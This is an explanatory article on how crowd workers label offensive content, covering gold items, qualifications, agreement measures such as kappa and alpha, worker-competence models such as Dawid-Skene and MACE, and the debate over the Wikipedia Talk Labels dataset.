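# Crowd-worker annotation of offensive content: gold items, native-English restrictions and guideline wording

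## How a crowd annotation job for offensive content works

Crowd annotation means paying many people over the internet to label texts, images or recordings, one small task at a time. It is mainly used to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new material. Builders of classifiers for hateful, offensive or toxic posts need thousands of examples, usually more than a research team can label itself, so many of them have hired crowd workers. The requester sets and pays for the task, the workers (or annotators) label the texts, and each text is called an item.

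Requesters use gold items, qualifications and guidelines to control the quality of labels. A gold item, or test question, is an item whose answer the requester has fixed in advance and mixed in with the others to score the workers. A qualification is a condition for entry, such as passing a test, living in a particular country or speaking English as a first language. A guideline is the full set of written instructions, including a definition of what counts as hateful or offensive. These controls address two problems that are easily confused. Workers may disagree with one another, or they may agree but label something other than what the requester wanted to measure.

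### The platforms

Three marketplaces recur in the research. CrowdFlower started in San Francisco in 2007 and later took the name Figure Eight, according to a company release that Dataversity quoted. Appen (2019), an Australian data company, announced that it had completed its purchase of Figure Eight on April 2 of that year. A 2017 paper that names CrowdFlower and a 2019 paper that names Figure Eight therefore describe the same business. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report a crowd of more than 1 million contractors and half-year revenue of $119.9 million, up 17%, though revenue outside its China division fell 27% as the volume of traditional work shrank. The growth came largely from work on generative AI.

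Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker there, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it opened in late 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Kauffman lists content moderation among the tasks.

Prolific, which many academics now use, is smaller and reports over 200,000 active participants. They fill in detailed profiles before they see any study. Requesters can show a task only to people who gave certain profile answers, which is how a native-English restriction works in practice. Gordon (2026), in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, reports that Prolific admits 13% of the people on its waitlist and that 55% of those pass onboarding, or about 7 in every 100. The article was written for Prolific's own site,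 so its harsh account of data quality on Mechanical Turk comes from a competitor.

### What the labels mean

The requester of each job picks a label, such as "hate speech" or "toxic", and writes a definition for it. These definitions differ between requesters, and no authority sets a standard one.

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the speaker intends to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. The definition deliberately excludes much coarse language, such as slurs in quoted rap lyrics. Offensive language is usually a broader label. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) applies it to every post containing profanity and to all insults and threats, veiled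 or direct.

Toxicity is the main label of Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service separately scores insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

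*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) uses the label "personal attack" in a study of Wikipedia, whose policy forbids such attacks. This label can also be broad, though it sounds like the narrowest of the four. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) counted sarcasm, condescension and accusations of ignorance as personal attacks. In borderline cases, it also counted rude replies that did not engage with the comment above them.

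A tweet can fit one of these labels but not the others. "IM FREEEEE!!!! WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE", from the dataset of Zampieri and colleagues, is offensive under their definition because it contains a swear word. It is not hate speech or a personal attack, because it mentions no group or individual. Whether it is toxic depends on whether the worker thinks this kind of swearing drives people out of a conversation, and most would probably think not. Davidson and colleagues report a tweet that workers marked as hate speech although it has no swear words or slurs. It asserts that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States.

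### One comment's path through a job

Suppose an editor writes on a Wikipedia discussion page, "You obviously can't read. Leave the article alone." This section follows that invented comment through the annotation job that Wulczyn and colleagues ran on CrowdFlower.

The researchers first drew 37,611 comments at random from a collection of 63 million. Only 0.9% of them were attacks, far too few to train a classifier on, so the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. In this second group, 16.9% were attacks. On those figures, roughly 13,200 of the 13,500 attacks in the finished dataset came from blocked users, so a classifier trained on it learns mostly from the kind of attack that moderators had already caught.

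Other requesters use keywords to raise the share of offensive content in their samples. Davidson and colleagues took about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate terms. Even in this sample, the majority label was hate speech for only 5% of tweets. Zampieri and colleagues reached their target of about 30% offensive tweets by searching for phrases such as "he is" and political words such as "MAGA" and "antifa". As a result, half of their dataset is political.

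The instruction page comes next. Wulczyn and colleagues asked, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Workers could mark an attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, reported or quoted, or of another kind, or they could mark that there was none. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the highest agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it does not test whether the wording matches the meaning of an attack in Wikipedia's policy.

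Some requesters write longer instructions. Davidson and colleagues gave workers a definition with a paragraph of explanation, and told them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The instructions reprinted in *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (2022) explain *ad hominem* arguments, which attack a person's character or motive instead of their reasoning. A worker who had read those instructions would probably mark the invented comment as an attack without much thought, while a worker with only the Wikipedia question would have to decide whether a jibe about reading is an attack or just bad manners.

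Before seeing any real comments, each worker took a quiz of ten gold items, which the researchers drew from a set balanced between attacks and harmless comments. Workers who scored below 70%, about the worst 2%, were excluded. Gold items continued to appear during the work at a rate of 10%. Unlike attention checks, which have an obvious or dictated answer and catch only people who are not reading, gold items can be as hard or as debatable as the requester chooses.

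The system works much the same way today. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a quiz followed by a work phase in which pages mix gold items with ordinary ones. The requester sets the number of gold items per page and the minimum accuracy, and can discard the work of anyone who falls below it. Workers normally see the right answer and the reason for it after each gold item, but the requester can hide both to keep workers from sharing answers. Workers can contest an item they think is unfair. If the requester then corrects or disables it, the software recalculates everyone's score, and workers it had locked out may return.

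The feedback workers get from gold items matters as much as the filtering. Appen recommends gold items for teaching the task, and a worker who twice sees "attack" given as the answer for a condescending remark learns how the requester wants such remarks labelled. Gold items can therefore shift labels towards the requester's view even when no worker fails them.

Wulczyn and colleagues collected at least ten labels per comment, each from a different worker. To measure how much the extra labels helped, they tested how well groups of different sizes predicted the majority view of ten other workers. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen harmless comment. One worker scored 88.5%, three together 95.5%, five 97.1% and ten 98.5%. Most of the gain comes from the second and third labels, which may be why cheaper designs stop there.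 Zampieri and colleagues collected two labels per tweet and added a third only when the first two differed, about 40% of the time.

Suppose seven of the ten workers call the comment an attack. The requester then combines the ten labels into one, a step known as aggregation. The usual method is majority vote, which labels the comment an attack, just as if all ten workers had agreed. If no label wins a majority, as happened with some of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, the requester may drop the item from the dataset. The items lost this way are the ones people disagree on most.

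Wulczyn and colleagues also tried keeping the split, so that the comment entered training as 70% attack and 30% not. When they used these shares instead of majority labels, their best classifier's AUC rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. The gain is small but notable, because that test used the majority view as its target. The correlation between the classifier's scores and the share of workers who saw an attack rose from 0.59 to 0.68, which is less surprising because majority labels leave out the shares.

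The finished classifier then scored all 63 million comments in the collection in place of the workers. It matched the majority of ten workers better than a group of three workers did. When the researchers set a cut-off to turn its scores into yes or no, the classifier flagged 63% of the comments that most workers had called attacks, and 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks by the same standard. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that they knew little about their 4,053 workers, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

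### What disagreement means

Three of the ten workers thought the invented comment was not an attack. Whether they were wrong depends on what the job was for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes. In descriptive annotation, the requester asks workers for their own judgement, as in a survey. A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs this kind. In prescriptive annotation, which an engineer needs when enforcing a social media company's content policy, the requester asks workers to apply a written rule whatever they think themselves.

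A prescriptive design treats the three dissenters' labels as a sign of error. Either the workers misapplied the guideline or it failed to cover the case, so the requester can retrain them or rewrite the rule. Majority vote is reasonable here because it can outvote mistakes. Because the rule is written down, outsiders can also read it and object to it. But no guideline covers everything, and workers rely on their own views in the cases it leaves out.

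Under a descriptive design, the three may hold a different view, which is what the requester paid to learn. They may also have misread the comment or clicked carelessly, and without a correct answer on file, it is hard to tell which. Majority vote makes little sense here because it discards minority opinions that the requester wants to record. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of workers, so three or ten are far too few.

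The effect of these controls depends on the purpose of the job. Gold items suit prescriptive work because they require a right answer. In descriptive work, a gold item on a debatable post penalises annotators for giving the opinions they were hired to give. A native-English restriction may serve as a test of competence in a prescriptive job, but in a descriptive job it determines whose opinions the dataset includes.

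Many requesters never chose between recording a range of beliefs and applying one belief consistently, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting datasets do neither. The Wikipedia job arguably falls between the two. Its gold items relied on there being correct answers, but workers got no detailed rule for answering its question, and its best classifier used disagreement among workers as information. Detailed rules can make a large difference, as Röttger and colleagues found when they gave three groups of workers different instructions for the same tweets.

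### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two workers give the same label. It flatters jobs in which one label is rare. If hardly any posts are hateful, two workers who answer "not hateful" almost every time will agree almost every time, whether or not they can recognise hate. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

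A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two workers label the same 100 posts, each marks 10 as hateful, and their labels match on 90. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would say "hateful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the posts and "not hateful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each worker had marked half the posts as hateful, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90 matches would have given a kappa of 0.80.

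| | Each marks 10 of 100 hateful | Each marks 50 of 100 hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hateful | 5 | 45 |
| Only one says hateful | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says hateful | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first case, the two workers agreed on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked as hateful, which helps explain the low figure. Real jobs also show a gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments but had a kappa of 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.87.

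Kappa therefore depends on the sample as well as on the workers. In the random Wikipedia sample, where 0.9% of comments are attacks, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on about 98% of comments. Adding likely attacks to the sample lowers this chance agreement, so kappas from datasets with different shares of offensive posts are not directly comparable.

The version of kappa in this example, Cohen's, is for two workers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, but in its standard form it needs the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha does not. It starts from disagreement:

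alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each worker's own rate of saying "hateful", while alpha pools all the labels and calculates expected disagreement as the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ. In the first case above, the pool holds 20 "hateful" and 180 "not hateful" labels, so expected disagreement is 0.181 and alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the practical advantage of working when some labels are missing. It can also count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one. Wulczyn and colleagues chose alpha because their workers had labelled overlapping but different sets of comments. They obtained 0.45, which they describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour.

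Neither kappa nor alpha can detect a mistake that the workers share. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but words demeaning to women as merely offensive, although the definition in the instructions covered insults to members of any targeted group. Workers who share this habit will agree on a sexist tweet, which raises kappa and alpha even though their label doesn't fit the definition.

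## Which workers a gold-item test lets through

Workers who share a mistake can agree perfectly, so many requesters also check workers against an outside standard: the answers fixed for the gold items. Simple probability shows a good deal about how such a test sorts workers. Treat each gold item as a separate trial in which a worker matches the requester's answer key with probability p. If a worker needs at least m matches out of n items, then

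P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = m, m + 1, ..., n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of a certain number of heads in a run of coin tosses.

### Guessers

The Wikipedia job had a quiz of ten gold items and a pass mark of 70%. A worker who picks between two labels at random has a 50% chance of getting each item right, so all 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven right answers, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. That makes 176 passing sequences, so a worker who guesses passes about 17% of the time.

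Gold items embedded in the later work make a guesser less likely to pass. If the worker answers 20 more and the requester applies the same 70% threshold to all 30 together, a guesser needs 21 matches and gets them 2.1% of the time, or 1.5% if they must also have passed the quiz. But when one item in ten is gold, 20 gold items come with 180 ordinary ones, so a guesser who passes the quiz may label many comments before failing, and the requester then has to discard those labels.

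| How often the worker matches the key | 10 items, 7 needed | 10 items, 8 needed | 30 items, 21 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% | 17% | 18% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Raising the pass mark to 80% also keeps out most guessers, but it rejects 7% of the workers who match the key 90% of the time. A longer test rejects almost none of them. Very short tests are unreliable. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, excluded a worker who got two of three attention checks right, because the pass mark was 80%. With three checks, that mark allows no misses, so a worker who is right 90% of the time would have a 27% chance of failing.

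The calculation assumes that workers answer alone. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists collusion among the known weaknesses of gold items, and a guesser who gets the gold answers from someone else passes every time.

### Why requesters balance gold sets

About 12% of the comments in the finished Wikipedia dataset are attacks. If a requester drew gold items in that proportion, a worker who always answered "not an attack" would match 88% of them on average. On a ten-item quiz, this worker would fail only if four or more items were attacks, and would therefore pass 98% of the time. On a set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless comments, a worker who always gives the same answer, whether "attack" or "not an attack", scores 50% and fails.

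The balance has to hold within each quiz. If the requester draws ten items at random from a balanced pool, some quizzes will contain seven or more harmless comments, and a worker who always answers "not an attack" will pass 17% of the time, as often as a worker who guesses at random.

A balanced set can also let through workers who flag too many harmless comments. A worker who flags 95% of attacks but also 25% of harmless comments has an expected score of 85% on a balanced set, which will usually pass. In 1,000 comments from the real job, they would flag 114 of the 120 attacks and 220 of the 880 harmless comments, so about two-thirds of their flags would be wrong. The requester can spot this by scoring the two kinds of gold item separately.

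### Contested gold items

So far we have assumed that the key is right and that workers are either careful or careless. Now suppose that 80% of workers understand "personal attack" as the requester does and match the key on 90% of gold items. The other 20% are just as careful, but they count condescending remarks as attacks and the requester does not. Because the gold set includes many such remarks, these workers match the key on only 60% of gold items.

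On the ten-item quiz, 99% of the first group and 38% of the dissenters pass. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 790 of the 800 in the first group get in, along with 76 of the 200 dissenters. The dissenters' share therefore falls from 20% of applicants to 9% of the workforce. Adding 20 embedded gold items, which worked well against guessers, reduces it to 4%.

Suppose everyone in one group labels a condescending comment an "attack" and no one in the other group does. The quiz lowers the expected share of "attack" labels on that comment from 20% to 9%. The chance that two randomly chosen workers agree on it rises from 68% to 84%, and the chance that a panel of five gives it at least one "attack" label falls from 67% to 37%. Agreement rises even though no worker has become more careful or changed their mind.

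The binomial formula may understate this effect because it treats a dissenter's mismatches as random. If every quiz contained exactly four condescending remarks and the dissenters matched the key on everything else, they would all score six out of ten and fail.

The 2% exclusion rate in the Wikipedia job suggests that its gold items were not like this, because the quiz would have turned away about 13% of applicants if they had matched the groups described above. Either few workers held a different view of what an attack is, or few of the gold items touched on that difference.

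Clear-cut gold items screen out guessers as well as hard ones do, without removing the workers who disagree with the requester. If these dissenters match the key on 90% of the clear-cut items, as everyone else does, they pass 99% of the time and remain 20% of the workforce. A guesser still passes 17% of the time, because guessing succeeds equally often on easy and hard items.

This makes clear-cut gold the right choice for descriptive annotation. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, used it to study disagreement about offensive tweets. Three expert linguists labelled a pool of tweets, and only the tweets they all agreed on became gold. Each group of five tweets contained one gold tweet. If a worker got it wrong, the researchers discarded that worker's labels for the whole group, and they later removed everyone whose overall accuracy on gold was below 70%.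 Even after this filtering, the five workers who labelled each tweet were unanimous on only 43% of the 10,753 tweets and split three to two on 28%.

A prescriptive job needs some harder gold items. A worker who has never opened the guideline can probably recognise a death threat, so a quiz made up of death threats doesn't test whether they would apply the requester's rule to a condescending remark. The requester of a prescriptive job can reasonably reject workers who follow their own view, but only if the guideline determines the answer. If it doesn't cover condescension, the answer key records only the requester's opinion, and the quiz selects people who happen to share it.

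The miss rate helps requesters find such items. Appen's software lists it for each gold item, and a requester can mark an item as reviewed and keep it, however many people miss it. Keeping a frequently missed item is defensible when the guideline clearly covers the case. In a descriptive job, a high miss rate among otherwise reliable workers is a good reason to remove the item from the gold set and keep it as data.

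### Estimating competence without an answer key

Requesters can also score workers without gold items, by comparing their labels with those of other workers. But workers disagree with the majority for different reasons. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), which examined toxicity labels, lists spammers, people who make occasional mistakes and people who interpret the text differently. It recommends removing only the first two groups.

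The oldest method in wide use comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each person recording a patient's details made errors when nobody knew the true answer. Their model has two sets of unknowns:

- π(k), the share of items whose true label is k
- θ_j(k, l), the probability that worker j gives the label l to an item whose true label is k

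Given these, the probability that item i has the true label k is

P(k | labels on item i) ∝ π(k) × Π θ_j(k, y_ij), multiplied over the workers j who labelled it

where y_ij is the label that worker j gave. The algorithm begins with rough estimates, uses them to work out the probable true labels, re-estimates each worker's error rates from those, and repeats until the figures settle.

The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two unnamed labels, which may as well be "attack" and "harmless". One item in five is an attack, and three workers vote on a comment:

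| | Says "attack" when it is one | Says "attack" when it is harmless | Vote on this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 75% | 40% | Attack |
| Worker 2 | 65% | 30% | Attack |
| Worker 3 | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

For "attack", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "harmless", it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of an attack is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three workers voted for it. The probability is low because attacks are rare, the first two workers raise many false alarms, and the third seldom misses an attack. A worker who gives the same answer to every comment does not affect the result, because their term is the same for both labels and cancels out.

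Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a simpler model aimed at spammers. For each item, worker j either gives the true label, with probability θ_j, or "spams" and picks a label from a personal distribution ξ_j that has nothing to do with the item:

P(worker j gives label a | true label t) = θ_j × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

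θ_j is the worker's competence score. Hovy and colleagues compared these scores with workers' real accuracy on three language tasks that had expert answers. Scores from the better version of MACE correlated with real accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, while workers' average raw agreement with others correlated with it at 0.73 to 0.81. MACE can also use gold items as known answers. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) later tested six models on four datasets and found that those with separate estimates for each worker generally did better.

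All of these tasks had a right answer, such as which sense of a word a sentence uses. Offensive content is less suited to MACE, which assumes that a worker who tries always gives the true label and therefore treats every departure from the inferred truth as spam. Hovy and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic.

Suppose ten workers label the same 100 comments, of which 20 are plain attacks, 40 are plainly harmless and 40 are condescending. Seven workers label the condescending ones harmless and three label them attacks. All ten are careful and completely consistent. MACE will infer that the majority labels are correct, which gives 20 attacks and 80 harmless comments. The three dissenters labelled all 20 attacks and half of the other 80 comments as "attack". The values that fit this best are θ = 0.5 and a ξ that always picks "attack", so MACE models the three as spammers who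 click "attack" on half of all comments regardless of content. The Dawid-Skene model would instead give them a 50% false-alarm rate, which doesn't imply spamming but still treats their labels for the condescending comments as errors.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports this problem in real data. It tested MACE and two other filters on fairly subjective tasks and found that they could remove workers who held minority opinions but were not spammers, which distorted the spread of labels. Most spammers labeled much like good workers. Those who could be reliably identified tended to follow a fixed pattern, so their labels were less random than those of honest workers, whereas such filters look for unusual behavior.

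### Filtering until agreement reaches a target

Some requesters also delete low-scoring workers' labels until agreement reaches a chosen threshold. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers how long a tweet's author would stay in a city. For each batch, they calculated MACE scores, deleted all the labels of the lowest-scoring worker, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68. Of the five labels collected per tweet, an average of 2.5 remained after all the filtering.

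The same procedure applied to the ten careful workers gives these results:

| Workers left | Dissenters left | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 |

A target of 0.6 removes one dissenter, a target of 0.7 removes two, and a target of 0.8 removes all three, leaving workers who agree perfectly. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the workers who agree least always improves the score, whatever the quality of their labels, and that there is no natural place to stop before a single worker is left. If a team reaches an alpha of 0.68 this way, the figure mainly reflects its target of 0.6 and is not evidence that the labels are reliable, though the deleted workers may well have been careless. Yu and colleagues say they discarded about 30% of the crowd labels because workers failed sanity checks or clicked at random.

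A requester cannot tell from low agreement alone whether they have removed a careless worker or a careful one who disagrees with the majority. The TikTok researchers excluded a second person, who had passed the attention checks but whose average kappa with the other workers was 0.13 on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. That looks like carelessness, but in the ten-worker example each dissenter has a kappa of only 0.29 with each member of the majority, despite making no mistakes. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, notes that using disagreement as a measure of quality assumes a prescriptive aim.

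### Estimating severity

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus does not require workers to agree. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 workers in the United States rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Workers answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was hate speech, whether it was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The researchers combined the answers into one score on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

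The method, which takes its name from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimates the comment, the question and the worker together:

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a worker chooses an answer over the next less hateful one, such as "strongly agree" over "agree". θ_n is how hateful comment n is, δ_i is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on question i, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer k. The remaining term, α_j, is called the severity of worker j, which is misleading. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that a worker with high severity is *less* likely to call a comment hateful, because their threshold is higher.

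If a comment has θ = 1 and δ and τ are both zero, a worker with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2 and picks the more hateful of the two answers 88% of the time. A worker with a severity of +1 has log-odds of 0 and picks it half the time. The model predicts this disagreement and corrects for each worker's severity when it scores the comment.

To do this, the model has to distinguish a worker with a low threshold from one who happened to get nasty comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore had each worker rate 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set, and made sure that each worker saw comments from across the whole range. Four workers reviewed each ordinary comment, and the batches overlapped so that shared comments linked all the workers, directly or indirectly. The researchers removed workers whose answers fitted the model badly, so the test depended more on whether a person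 rated consistently than on whether they agreed with the majority.

The three dissenters would probably do well under this system if they only had a lower threshold for hostility. But the model gives each worker a single severity. If someone is strict about racist slurs and relaxed about sexist ones, the model will either average the two thresholds or treat the person as a poor fit. If nearly all workers share this pattern, as Davidson and colleagues suspected of theirs, the sexist comments themselves will get low scores. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that raters can be both reliable and biased. Agreement can also hide a faulty question. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models agreed closely on the violence question even though its answer scale did not work properly.

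### Disagreement as information, and as error

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued early and forcefully for keeping disagreement. They asked crowd workers what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Workers all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but split on one that said people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce. The second sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but does not quite say so, and the split measured how unclear it was, which a single label would not have recorded.

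Aroyo and Welty still removed bad workers. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that nobody would be penalized for getting a difficult batch. Then they measured how far each worker's answers differed from everyone else's, and whether the worker tended to agree with any other individual. They marked workers as low quality only if they consistently differed from the crowd and generally agreed with nobody, and they report that these measures were over 90% effective at identifying poor workers. Under this rule, three dissenters who agreed with one another would probably be kept, but a lone dissenter might be removed.

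Keeping all disagreement preserves careless clicks along with opinions, but how much of it is error depends on the job. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers, where fewer than 25% of the disagreements were pure mistakes. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) examined 2,574 of the offensive tweets on which Leonardelli and colleagues' workers had disagreed. They attributed the disagreement mainly to subjectivity in 66% of the tweets, for instance over whether swearing is offensive, and to sloppy work in only 12 tweets, a low number they credit to the strict gold test.

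Twelve is surely an undercount of the slips. The linguists who sorted the tweets saw the text and the votes but not the workers, so they could recognise a slip only when a label was plainly absurd. On a debatable tweet, a careless label looks the same as a sincere opinion. But the labels on debatable tweets were not all noise. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on 900 tweets that had split workers three to two, and it scored 0.64, where random labels should have given about 0.5. A classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets scored 0.75.

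Repetition can help to separate the two. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is the stable tendency of worker i, and σ_ijt is whatever went wrong on that occasion, such as tiredness. A worker who labels the same comment again a week later will often not repeat a slip but will usually hold the same view. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, Chew and colleagues also allow each worker to have their own true answer, so a stable difference need not be an error. *ARTICLE* (2024) uses a similar idea, judging workers by their consistency with themselves instead of their distance from the majority.

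A worker who always clicks "not an attack" is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is not enough. Ten clear-cut gold items, five attacks and five non-attacks, would catch that worker and still let in all three careful dissenters.

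## What dataset builders report about gold items and qualifications

Readers need to see a quiz's gold items to judge whether it kept out careless workers or workers who sincerely disagreed with the expected answers. Wulczyn and colleagues describe the gold items in the Wikipedia job only as a balanced set of attacks and harmless comments. But the quiz excluded only about 2% of workers, which limits how much it can have changed the labels.

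Suppose the excluded workers had stayed and guessed, marking half of all comments as attacks. If 10% of the other workers marked a given comment as an attack, the expected share of "attack" labels would have risen from 10% to 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 50%, or 10.8%. The majority view of ten workers would almost never have changed. This assumes that the excluded workers would have labelled no more than their share, but someone who clicks at random can label far more comments than someone who reads them. The calculation also leaves out the embedded gold items, which may have removed more people later, and anything workers learned from seeing the right answers.

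After collecting the labels, Wulczyn and colleagues deleted a worker's labels for any comment the worker had marked as both an attack and harmless. They also dropped comments that most workers had flagged as not in English. To evaluate the whole procedure, they measured agreement among the workers and found an alpha of 0.45.

### Choosing the question by agreement

The researchers had also used agreement to choose the wording of their question. They do not list the rejected wordings or their scores, so it is hard to say how much the choice mattered. Selecting for agreement generally favours questions that workers can answer from something obvious in the text.

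In the earlier example, ten careful workers agreed on 20 plain attacks but split seven to three over 40 condescending comments, giving an alpha of 0.57. The requester could raise alpha to 1 by asking about "insults, threats or swearing aimed at someone", provided that all ten workers then left out condescension. Asking about "any hostile or condescending remark" could also raise alpha to 1, but the workers would then mark 60 comments as attacks instead of 20. The requester cannot tell from agreement which result is closer to Wikipedia's policy.

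Choosing a question's wording by alpha can also favour broad questions, because the same raw agreement gives a higher alpha when workers mark close to half of the items than when they mark only a few. A wording that leads workers to mark more comments as attacks can therefore score higher even if they disagree just as often.

Wulczyn and colleagues gave three examples with their wording: "you suck", "Bob sucks" and "Bob said Henri sucks". These are obvious insults, so they don't help a worker who is unsure about a sarcastic remark.

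The same paper allows a rough comparison between crowd labels and moderators' decisions. Wulczyn and colleagues estimate that only 17.9% of attacks in 2015 were followed by a warning or a block within seven days. They conclude that many attacks go unmoderated, which is probably true, since volunteers cannot read every discussion page. But the figure would also be low if crowd workers, and the classifier trained on their labels, classed as attacks some remarks that Wikipedia's moderators would allow. Having moderators label a sample of the same comments would show how much this difference in standards contributes to the low figure.

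### Phipps and Munro on the Wikipedia labels

Phipps (2017), in *Putting the Linguistics into Kaggle Competitions*, criticised the labels on Wikipedia comments in a Kaggle machine-learning competition. Phipps originally complained that the researchers had done little to measure agreement and had relied on a ten-question test. Robert Munro (2017), in *A Step in the Right Direction for NLP*, replied that this account was incomplete because it left out the gold items embedded in the later work. Munro calls CrowdFlower's platform "our software", so he was partly defending his company's product. But his correction was right, and Phipps changed the post two days after publishing it.

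Munro also put the probability of "deliberately bad or misinterpreted results" at less than one in a million, without showing a calculation. A figure that low is plausible for deliberately bad results. If 2% of workers click at random, the chance that at least six of the ten on a comment do so is about one in 80 million. But many workers can share the same misinterpretation. If 30% of the workers who pass the test understand "attack" more broadly than the requester does, they will form a majority on about one in 21 panels of ten. Gold items can lower this figure only if they include the kind of comment on which the two readings differ.

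Phipps also complained about who the workers were, and the reply did not dispute the facts. According to the demographic data, 18% were native English speakers, 65% were men, 54% were under 30 and 68% had a degree. Phipps concluded that the labels show what "young, educated, non-native English speaking men think counts as toxic". That goes too far, because if the four characteristics were independent of one another, only about 20% of workers would have had all of them (0.82 × 0.65 × 0.54 × 0.68). The percentages also can't show whether these workers label comments differently from anyone else.

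The published dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, includes some demographic data for each worker, so anyone can compare labels by gender, age, education or first language. Munro proposed using the data to test whether women agree with other women more than with men and, if the gold items were available, whether any group does worse on them. Where groups differ, a researcher could recombine the labels, for example by using equal numbers of men and women from the ten workers who labeled each comment.

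Balancing the panels would be easier by gender than by first language. If workers were spread evenly over the comments, the average panel of ten would include three or four women but fewer than two native English speakers. About one panel in seven would have no native speaker (0.82^10 ≈ 0.14). Balancing by first language would mean discarding most of the labels or giving a few people's labels great weight.

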